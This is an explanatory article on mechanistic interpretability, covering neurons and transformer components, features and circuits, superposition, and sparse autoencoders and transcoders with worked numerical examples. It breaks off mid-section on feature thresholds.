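# Features and connections inside neural networks, and what it means when a feature fires

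## Neurons, weights and the proposal to read them as features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what trained neural networks do by studying the computations inside them. Many researchers in the field describe a network as a set of features joined by weighted connections. A feature is, roughly, an internal detector for something a person can recognise, such as a curved edge in a photograph or a mention of Paris in a sentence. Most features are inactive on any one input, and researchers say that the active ones "fire". Much of this vocabulary comes from work on models that classify photographs, but researchers now apply it mainly to language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

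Nobody programs the detectors into a neural network. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Finding out what it learned is a separate task that starts with the parts of the calculation.

### Neurons, weights and activations

A neural network is a long calculation built out of many small ones of the same kind. The small calculation is the neuron, also called a unit. A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total alone and replaces a negative one with zero. With inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and bias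 $b$, the output is

$$\max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5, 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. On the inputs 3, 1 and 2, the total is 1.5 + 2 − 2 − 0.5 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1. If the last input rises from 2 to 4, its negative weight lowers the total to −1, and the neuron outputs 0.

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs on a given input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layers before it. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, or vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Without the cut-off at zero, or some other nonlinear step, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can.

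Training sets a network's weights, which start out random. An automatic procedure called gradient descent compares the network's output with the desired output on example after example, each time shifting the weights slightly in a direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights stay the same for every photograph or sentence the network processes, while the activations change with each input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the researcher Chris Olah compares the weights to a compiled program, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs but that people can hardly read. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he also compares a layer's activations to the state of a running program, and a neuron or combination of neurons to one of its variables. In these terms, a claim about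 the weight between two neurons describes the program, while a claim about which neurons fired describes a single run of it.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models have a design called the transformer, which keeps one running vector for each token. This vector is the residual stream. It begins as a list of numbers that the model looks up for the token, and each layer then adds to it. A standard layer has two components, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream on arrival at layer $\ell$, the layer computes

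$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each component only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the components so far. Barez and colleagues explain that this lets researchers break the computation into separate contributions. The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers commonly treat as a fixed multiplier for a given input.

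The MLP acts on each token by itself, and it contains the neurons of the kind described above. One grid of weights, $W_1$, turns the residual stream into the inputs of a hidden layer, usually much wider than the stream. The function $\sigma$ (ReLU in the original transformer) acts on each hidden neuron separately, and another grid, $W_2$, turns the results back into an update for the stream:

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

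Some newer models, such as Meta's Llama 3, use gated functions instead of ReLU. Their neurons can output negative numbers, so an output is not always either zero or above zero.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention module consists of several attention heads running in parallel. For every token, each head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies a token's query against the keys of the tokens available to it and converts the scores into proportions that sum to one,

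$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $Q$ and $K$ collect the queries and keys and $d_{\text{head}}$ is their length. It then blends the values in those proportions and adds the result, after one more set of weights, to the token's stream. The weights that produce queries, keys and values are fixed like any others. The proportions are not, and so the route that information takes through a transformer differs from sentence to sentence.

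Researchers therefore describe a head by where it attends (its query-key, or QK, circuit) and what information it moves (its output-value, or OV, circuit). In Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah describes some familiar heads in terms of features. When a feature X is active on one token, a previous-token head writes a different feature on the next token that means "the previous token was X". A copying head responds to X by making the model more likely to output X. An induction head also copies, but it attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current one. If "Harry Potter" has appeared earlier in a text, an induction head can attend from a later "Harry" back to "Potter" and make "Potter" more likely as the next word.

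### Where the word "firing" comes from

Most neurons in the cortex communicate by short electrical pulses called action potentials, or spikes. Wulfram Gerstner's *What's Different with Spiking Neurons?* uses the integrate-and-fire model as a simple account of such a cell. In this model, incoming pulses raise the cell's voltage while some of the charge leaks away. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell fires, meaning that it emits a spike, and the voltage drops back. A spike either occurs or does not. McCulloch and Pitts's *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943) starts from this "all-or-none" character, treats each firing as a proposition that is true or false, and uses formal logic to analyse nets of idealised neurons, from which artificial neurons descend.

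Later models replaced the yes-or-no event with a continuous number, which neuroscientists interpret as a firing rate, usually defined as the number of spikes in a time window divided by the window's length. Gerstner shows that neurons in the brain cannot signal one another with this rate because averaging takes too long. A sensible average needs at least five or ten spikes, which takes 100 to 500 milliseconds at typical cortical rates. People can tell pictures with animals from pictures without them in under 200 milliseconds, and that time includes a chain of processing steps. A rate averaged over many similar neurons at one instant avoids the problem. The exact timing of spikes may also carry information, which a single number per neuron leaves out.

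An artificial neuron in a transformer or image classifier outputs one number for each token or, in an image model, for each position in the image. It emits no spikes, so when researchers say that it fired, they mean that this number was above zero.

### Three claims about what is inside

In an essay written at OpenAI, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed treating individual neurons, and even individual weights, as objects worth serious study. Their main specimen was InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They put forward three claims:

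- Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and understand in the same way.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks (universality).

A direction here is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, such as 0.8 times the activation of one neuron plus 0.6 times that of another. The simplest case is a single neuron, and the essay mostly deals with single neurons. A circuit is a part of the network made up of some features and the weighted connections between them.

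*Zoom In* calls these claims "deliberately speculative". It compares them with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of those survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. *Zoom In* also acknowledges that many researchers would reject even its first claim. Sceptics held that image networks respond mostly to texture or to patterns no person would notice, and that researchers who reported neurons for eyes or wheels had misread them. Six years later, Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings but has well-documented exceptions.

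### The curve-detector circuit

To answer the sceptics, the group needed a case simple enough to check thoroughly, and it chose curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position of an image. The ten neurons respond to curved lines and edges, most strongly to those with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most to a different orientation. As a curve rotates, one neuron stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts. The network was trained only to classify photographs, not to find curves.

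Neuron 3b:379, for example, has an average total of about −200 before ReLU and fires in just 11% of cases across the dataset, usually weakly. Strong firing is rare and coincides with clear curves in the right orientation. Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence that neurons like this one respond to curves.

The weights show that the network builds the detectors in 3b mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A 5×5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one, with one weight for each position of the early detector relative to the later one. When the early detector fires at a given position, a positive weight raises the later neuron's total, which excites it, and a negative weight lowers the total, which inhibits it.

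When the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron's total is high when short pieces of curve appear all along the arc, each aligned with the arc at that point. When the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. Suppose five positions on the arc each have a weight of 2 from the matching detector and −2 from the opposing one. A curve that activates the matching detector at strength 1 in all five places adds 10 to the total. A curve that bends the other way and activates the opposing detector equally strongly subtracts 10, and ReLU turns the negative result into zero. If the preferred orientations differ only a little, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the two curves line up better. The whole pattern rotates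 with the later detector's preferred orientation.

One can read this as a procedure for finding curves. To test that reading, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, set the weights of a small network by hand, following the procedure they believed they had found. The hand-built neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the account captures most of what the neurons do, since an account that was merely plausible would not have produced working detectors.

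This account covers the larger weights, and Cammarata and colleagues did not understand the role of many smaller ones. The published grids are also slightly simplified, because each multiplies together two successive steps of the network and ignores the ReLU between them. Although the team thought the basics of a family were usually visible at a glance, they spent months on the curve family, which they had expected to take a week. The companion survey, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, covers 1,056 neurons, but these make up only the early part of the network.

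Olah and colleagues also found larger circuits, including one that spans four layers and detects dogs' heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each pathway inhibits the other. Both pathways excite neurons in later layers, which therefore fire for a dog's head facing either way. The researchers were somewhat surprised by this structure, since a cruder network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

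### Whether the same features recur

The 2020 essay offered only what it called anecdotal evidence for universality. Curve detectors had turned up in four image networks of different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), and a couple of low-level features also appeared in models trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection. The essay also raised an objection to stronger-looking evidence, which is that two neurons in different networks can fire on nearly the same images and still be different features, as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies might. If features recur widely, researchers could catalogue them once, in something like a periodic table. Otherwise, each important model needs its own study, and the work may go out of date when the model does.

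*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that early attempts to match neurons between networks had limited success, but that in 2024 Gurnee and colleagues found neurons with consistent meanings in independently trained copies of the language model GPT-2. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) presents matched "Rosetta Neurons" from separately developed families of language models with up to 14 billion weights. It also presents neurons shared by an image generator and a model trained to link images and text. These matches between some neurons do not show that whole networks agree.

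Barez and colleagues separate a weak and a strong version of the claim. The weak version holds that models converge on similar procedures, even if they encode them differently, and recurring features, circuits and attention patterns support it. The strong version holds that the internal representations themselves converge on one shared form. Less evidence supports this version, and recent studies have found that the similarity measures researchers use to defend it are fragile. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes some similar representations in artificial and biological networks but calls the extent of the match controversial.

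### Neurons with several meanings

Curve detectors are a favourable case because each has one evident function, which many neurons lack. A neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, fires for cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues generated images that make this neuron fire as strongly as possible. The images contained the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element among them, which ruled out the possibility that the neuron responds to some subtle quality that cats and cars share.

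Such neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic. Under the stricter definition in Barez and colleagues, a neuron must respond strongly to two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must alter the model's behaviour with respect to both. The 2020 essay attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has neurons, and expressed the hope that someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into features with one meaning each.

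Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. A weight between two curve detectors is easy to interpret, because it makes a piece of curve count for or against a larger curve. A weight leading out of neuron 4e:55 has no such interpretation, since the neuron sends the same signal whether the picture shows a cat or a car. Interpretation is even harder if the neuron at the other end is polysemantic too. "Zoom In" gives the example of two connected neurons with five meanings each, which amount to 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

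## What counts as a feature and how features are extracted

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is a poor unit of description, so researchers now look for features mainly among directions in a network's activation space. They find these directions by training a second network on the first network's activations. They disagree about what a feature is, and the same direction can count as a feature under one definition but not another.

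### Competing definitions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature and were not fully satisfied with any of them. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. It therefore includes "cat plus car" alongside "cat" and "car", even though "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two features. A narrower definition includes only properties that people can understand. It would exclude a chemical pattern that chemists haven't noticed but that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might use. The group preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Curves qualify because curve detectors appear in many vision models. Cats' faces and car fronts also qualify if a larger version of the vision model InceptionV1 would give each its own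 neuron. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because whether one network has a feature depends on what would happen in a larger network that nobody may have trained.

These definitions all describe a feature as something in the input, but many others place it inside the network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four things that interpretability researchers call features: single neurons, directions in activation space, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. They define a feature in purely geometric terms, as any subspace, meaning a direction or a flat set of directions. Even a direction chosen at random is a feature under this definition, and experiments are needed to find out whether it means anything.

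Barez and colleagues' survey defines a feature much more strictly, as a structure in activation space, usually a direction, whose activation both predicts a concept and has a causal influence on it. Suppose a direction is strongly active just before a language model declines a request. The direction predicts refusal well, but it counts as a feature only if strengthening or weakening it changes how readily the model refuses. Even if it passes this test, the model may also encode refusal elsewhere.

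A still more ambitious definition takes Olah's comparison with a compiled program literally and treats features as the variables of the algorithm that the network runs. But a network has no source code to recover, and more than one algorithm may fit what it does. Suppose a layer distinguishes red cups, blue cups, red plates and blue plates so that the next layer can name the object. The layer can be described with two features, colour and shape, or with four, one for each kind of object. Both descriptions predict the right output for every picture. The first looks more like a program's variables, but the second has only one feature active at a time, which current extraction methods favour. Researchers have given at least three accounts of what the MLP computes even in a tiny network that does addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, although they could check every possible input.

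Joshi and colleagues note that, in practice, "feature" now most often means an entry in a dictionary that an extraction tool has learned. Whatever the tool treats as a unit is then a feature. These features are easy to find and count, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the network uses them.

### "Feature" or "latent"

For this reason, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls the directions its tools learn "latents" and reserves "feature" for the concepts hypothesized to make up a model's activations. A forum answer in *What is a circuit?* makes a slightly different distinction, using "feature" for a property of the input and "latent" for the model's internal representation of it. Its example is the paper title *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, which concerns how models represent properties, not which properties they represent.

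In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues keep the word "feature" rather than using "latent". They cite the "feature detectors" of neuroscience and the "feature learning" of machine learning, and argue that "feature" better conveys these units' role in a computation, whereas "latent" refers to vectors in a space. Google's technical paper on its tools uses "latents", but Google DeepMind's introduction for general readers, *Gemma Scope*, describes features as detectors that light up when the AI recognises a concept.

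The choice of vocabulary matters when someone reports that a model has a feature for, say, fraud. They may mean only that an extraction tool has a unit that is active on texts about fraud, or they may mean that the model represents fraud as a distinct thing and uses that representation. McDougall and colleagues' vocabulary distinguishes these claims, while the more common vocabulary makes them easy to confuse.

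### The linear representation hypothesis

The extraction methods assume that features correspond to directions, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. Let $\phi$ be the direction for some concept and $h$ the activations of a layer. The inner product $\phi^\top h$, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, should then roughly measure how strongly the concept is present. Adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should push the model's behaviour towards the concept. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every concept works this way, and the activations break down into a sum:

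$$h \approx \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \alpha_3\phi_3 + \dots$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is the strength of one feature on the current input. The weak version says this of only some concepts.

An early sign came from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. Mikolov and colleagues found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if the space had a direction for gender. Elhage and colleagues also offer a reason to expect such directions. Networks consist mostly of weighted sums, and a neuron can pick out a direction with a single weighted sum. If the previous layer stored the information in a more complicated form, the neuron could not extract it in one step.

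The hypothesis claims only that the result of detecting a feature ends up as an amount along a fixed direction. The detection can still be complex, and recognising sarcasm, for example, may take many layers of nonlinear computation. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, partly because simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from a model's activations and partly because adding directions to those activations changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. The exceptions they report, including concepts that models represent along curves, are evidence against the strong version.

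If features are directions, we still need to know which directions to look at. In the hidden layer of an MLP, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such step. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in all the weights that read from it, and get the same outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to correspond to a feature, so researchers have to search for the directions that do.

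### Superposition

A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles. It can still store three features by superposition, that is, by letting their directions overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with three colours in a plane. Red, green and blue each get an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart:

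$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Each arrow's inner product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two. If the three features have strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the layer's activation is the point $h = x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + x_3w_3$. To read a feature back, one takes the inner product of $h$ with that feature's arrow and applies ReLU.

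| Features present | Inner products with $h$ | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red at 1, green at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only red is present, at 1, the overlap produces false readings of −0.5 for green and blue. ReLU sets both to zero, so the output is exactly right even though three features share two dimensions. When red and green are both at 1, the overlap reduces each reading to 0.5. If red is at 1 and green is at 0.5 or less, green reads as zero. When all three are at 1, their arrows cancel, and the layer looks the same as if no feature were present.

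Some of these errors come from the simple way of reading. As long as at most two colours are present, each point in the plane corresponds to only one combination, so a better procedure could recover the exact strengths. No procedure could do this when all three colours may be present, because different combinations can land on the same point. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of a dark red (only red, at 1/3) and a salmon pink (red at 1, green and blue at 2/3).

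Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. If each of the three features is independently present on 1% of inputs, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000, so the layer can represent a third feature with almost no interference. If each is present on half of inputs, two or more coincide half the time. Many properties of text are plausibly sparse, since most sentences have nothing to do with Paris, Korean grammar or tax law.

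Larger spaces are more generous. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A standard result, the Welch–Rankin bound, limits how small the overlaps can be. For $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, the largest inner product between two of them, ignoring its sign, is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}.$$

For three directions in two dimensions the limit is 0.5, so no arrangement improves on 120 degrees. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions the limit is only about 0.03, but many small overlaps can still add up when many features are active together. For features that are either on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the readout, with a suitable bias, correctly identifies which ones are on if the directions are arranged as well as possible and the number of active features stays below a limit that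 grows like $\sqrt d$. If the features switch on at random and a small chance of failure is acceptable, this limit is higher and grows like $d/\log n$.

To test whether training produces such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and training penalized errors on more important features more heavily. The network computed $h = Wx$ and then $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. With five features and two dimensions, when all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions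 in a pentagon have a positive inner product of about 0.31, which ReLU alone does not remove, but a negative bias $b$ can cancel it. In their experiments, a version without ReLU never used superposition, however sparse the features were.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can lead to superposition. However, the researchers had put the features into the data themselves, and they considered it very unclear how much of the result carries over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are consistent with this hypothesis but do not establish it. Polysemanticity and superposition are distinct, as the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues.

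A neuron can have several meanings without any superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a single on-off neuron and four situations that never coincide, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron fires only in situation A, the model predicts well there but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss drops to about 0.7, so training on next-word prediction favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build language models without superposition, but the neurons stayed hard to interpret, which is one reason they turned to extracting features from finished models.

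### Sparse autoencoders

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder. It belongs to a family of methods called dictionary learning, which neuroscientists and engineers had used for decades to describe images and signals as sums of a few elements from a large stock. The autoencoder reads the activations at one place in a model and tries to rebuild the same activations. In between, it has to express them with a few active features out of a large dictionary. If $x$ is the vector of activations, the encoder computes the feature activations $f$, and the decoder turns these back into an approximation $\hat x$:

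$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each feature has an encoder vector, which is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and a decoder vector, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The inner product of the encoder vector with $x$, plus a bias, determines how active the feature is. The feature then adds its decoder vector, multiplied by that activation, to the reconstruction. There are usually many more features than entries in $x$.

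Training changes only the autoencoder and leaves the language model as it was. In the classic version it minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + \dots)$$

over billions of activations. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second, the sparsity penalty, charges for every bit of feature activation, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the price.

The three colours show why the penalty is necessary. Suppose a dictionary contains the arrows for red, green and blue, and the activation is the point (1, 0). Red at 1 rebuilds it with zero reconstruction loss, but so does a combination of red at 1.5, green at 0.5 and blue at 0.5. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $2.5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours red alone. This is the right choice if the underlying features are sparse. For the salmon pink above, the same preference would give the wrong answer,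 because the reconstruction with the smallest penalty is a dark red.

An autoencoder could lower the penalty by making all activations tiny and all decoder vectors long, so researchers usually fix the decoder vectors at length 1. The penalty also pushes activations below their proper values, even when a feature is clearly present. Newer designs use thresholds to limit how many features are active instead of how strongly, either by penalizing the number directly or by keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations. Some features also stop responding to any input during training. Barez and colleagues put the share of such "dead" features at 10% to 50% in badly tuned autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly.

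Bricken and colleagues avoided more powerful forms of dictionary learning partly because these might find features that the language model itself cannot access. Finding the sparsest exact description of a vector is, in general, extremely hard computationally, and the model is certainly not doing it. A sparse autoencoder has about the same form as one of the model's own MLPs, so it should pick out roughly the features that the model can access. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the model actually uses those features.

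The loss also doesn't measure how the model later uses the activations, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that helps with reconstruction but has no effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues regarded this as an advantage because they could use the features' effects on the output as an independent check. McDougall and colleagues briefly trained a few of their autoencoders further with a loss that also penalizes changes to the model's predictions.

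### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point. It does not explain how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same two parts but a different target. It reads the residual stream where an MLP reads it and tries to rebuild what the MLP writes. With $x$ for the MLP's input and $y$ for its output,

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

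where $\sigma$ is ReLU or one of its relatives with a threshold. Training minimises $\lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2$ while keeping $f$ sparse. The transcoder is thus a substitute for the MLP, with a large number of mostly inactive features in place of the original neurons. McDougall and colleagues also trained "skip" transcoders, which add a term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the output. This extra grid of weights handles whatever part of the MLP's work is a plain weighted sum, and leaves the features to account for the rest.

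Transcoders are useful for studying connections between features because they replace the MLPs, which make those connections hard to calculate. Suppose a researcher uses autoencoders on the residual stream to find how much a feature in layer 5 contributes to one in layer 8. Part of the influence runs through the MLPs in between, and whether a hidden neuron there responds depends on everything else in the stream. The same increase in the first feature may therefore have a large effect on the second in one sentence and none in another.

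A transcoder feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, and a later transcoder feature takes the inner product of the stream with its own encoder vector. With the attention patterns and normalisation held fixed, the direct path between them is linear, so the first feature contributes its activation times a fixed number to the second feature's input. Any influence that passes through the MLPs in between appears as separate steps through other features.

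### Cross-layer transcoders

Ordinary transcoders treat each layer separately, but models often repeat or strengthen the same information over many layers. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is "Denmark". With one transcoder per layer, they found a seven-step chain of features for Copenhagen, each activating the next. Such chains give researchers much more to read but little more information, and if the tool misses one link, researchers can't follow the chain any further.

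Anthropic introduced the cross-layer transcoder to shorten them. Each of its features still reads the residual stream at a single layer, but can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ the activations of the features that read there, and $y^\ell$ the output of the MLP. Then

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

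JumpReLU is a version of ReLU with a threshold. Summing the contributions of features from layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers reconstructs the MLP output at layer $\ell$. A feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so it can have different effects at different layers.

All layers train at the same time. The loss adds up the squared errors $\lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell\rVert^2$ over the layers and includes a penalty for each feature of

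$$\lambda\,\tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\, a_i\right),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}$ collects the feature's decoder vectors and $c$ is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a feature that is already strongly active pays almost nothing for becoming stronger. The penalty thus comes closer to counting active features than the simple sum does. Because it multiplies the activation by the length of the decoder vectors, small activations with long vectors bring no saving either.

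For the Copenhagen prompt, the cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1. In a comparison of the two methods, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 without. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model really does build up "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the shorter path hides that.

Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of computing resources, because they need a separate grid of decoder weights from each layer to itself and to every later layer. A model with 17 layers needs 153 grids, compared with 17 for ordinary transcoders. This is presumably why Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights. Open-source software for training them exists, including the library presented in *CLT-Forge* (2026).

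### How many features

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training, so it does not measure how many features a model has. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. Most of their detailed study concerned a run with 4,096 features. The extracted features were generally much easier to interpret than the neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The group remained agnostic about whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

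By March 2025 the dictionaries were far larger. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. In the largest, an average of 235 features were active on each token, fewer than one in 100,000. The normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so by this measure the features missed about a fifth of the MLPs' output. A small 18-layer model was evidently easier to describe, since 10 million features, with 88 active per token, brought the error down to about 11.5%.

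Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat this on Claude and mostly rely on open models. When Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* in December 2025, it described the suite as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion weights, compared with 27 billion in the largest Gemma 3 model. *Qwen-Scope* followed in May 2026 with autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

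| Models | Tool | Dictionary size | Features active per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, all five sizes | Sparse autoencoders | About 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 | McDougall and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, all five sizes | Transcoders | About 16,000 to 256,000 | 10 to 150 | McDougall and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, two smallest sizes | Cross-layer transcoders | About 256,000 or 512,000 | 50 or 150 | McDougall and colleagues |
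| Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Sparse autoencoders | About 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 | *Qwen-Scope* |

The million-feature autoencoders cover only four layers of each Gemma model. Autoencoders for the other layers have at most about 256,000 features. The researchers also set targets for the number of active features, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many concepts a sentence involves.

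Other groups have worked on much larger models. *Under the hood of a reasoning model* describes two sparse autoencoders that the interpretability company Goodfire released for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, another large open model. The website Neuronpedia lists more releases, including autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. Transcoders are also more widely used now. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion weights, and uses several sets of transcoders that other groups had released.

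## What it means for a feature to fire

To find out whether a feature fires on a word, a researcher runs the language model on the text, takes the activation vector $x$ at that token, and passes it to the encoder of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder. For feature $i$, with encoder vector $e_i$ and bias $b_i$, the encoder computes a score:

$$a_i = e_i^\top x + b_i.$$

A threshold rule then turns the score into the feature's activation, and the feature fires if this activation is above zero. Bricken and colleagues first subtract a fixed vector from $x$, which has the same effect as choosing a different bias.

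Suppose a layer has three activations, and a feature S has the encoder vector (1, 0, 1), no bias and a threshold of 0.5. For a token with activations $x = (2,\, 1,\, -0.5)$, the score is $1 \times 2 + 0 \times 1 + 1 \times (-0.5) = 1.5$. This exceeds the threshold, so S fires with an activation of 1.5. For a second token with $x = (0.6,\, 1,\, -0.2)$, the score is $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$, so S doesn't fire and outputs 0. The pattern that S detects is partly present on the second token, but S would also output 0 if the score were −3. An output of 0 is therefore weak evidence that the property is completely absent.

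### Thresholds and rivals

The classic sparse autoencoder uses ReLU, which puts the threshold at zero. Under ReLU, S would fire on the second token too, at 0.4. A negative bias makes a ReLU feature harder to activate, but it also weakens the feature whenever it does fire. With a bias of −0.5, S would stay silent on the second token but output only 1.0 on the first. JumpReLU avoids this side effect by keeping the threshold separate from the strength:

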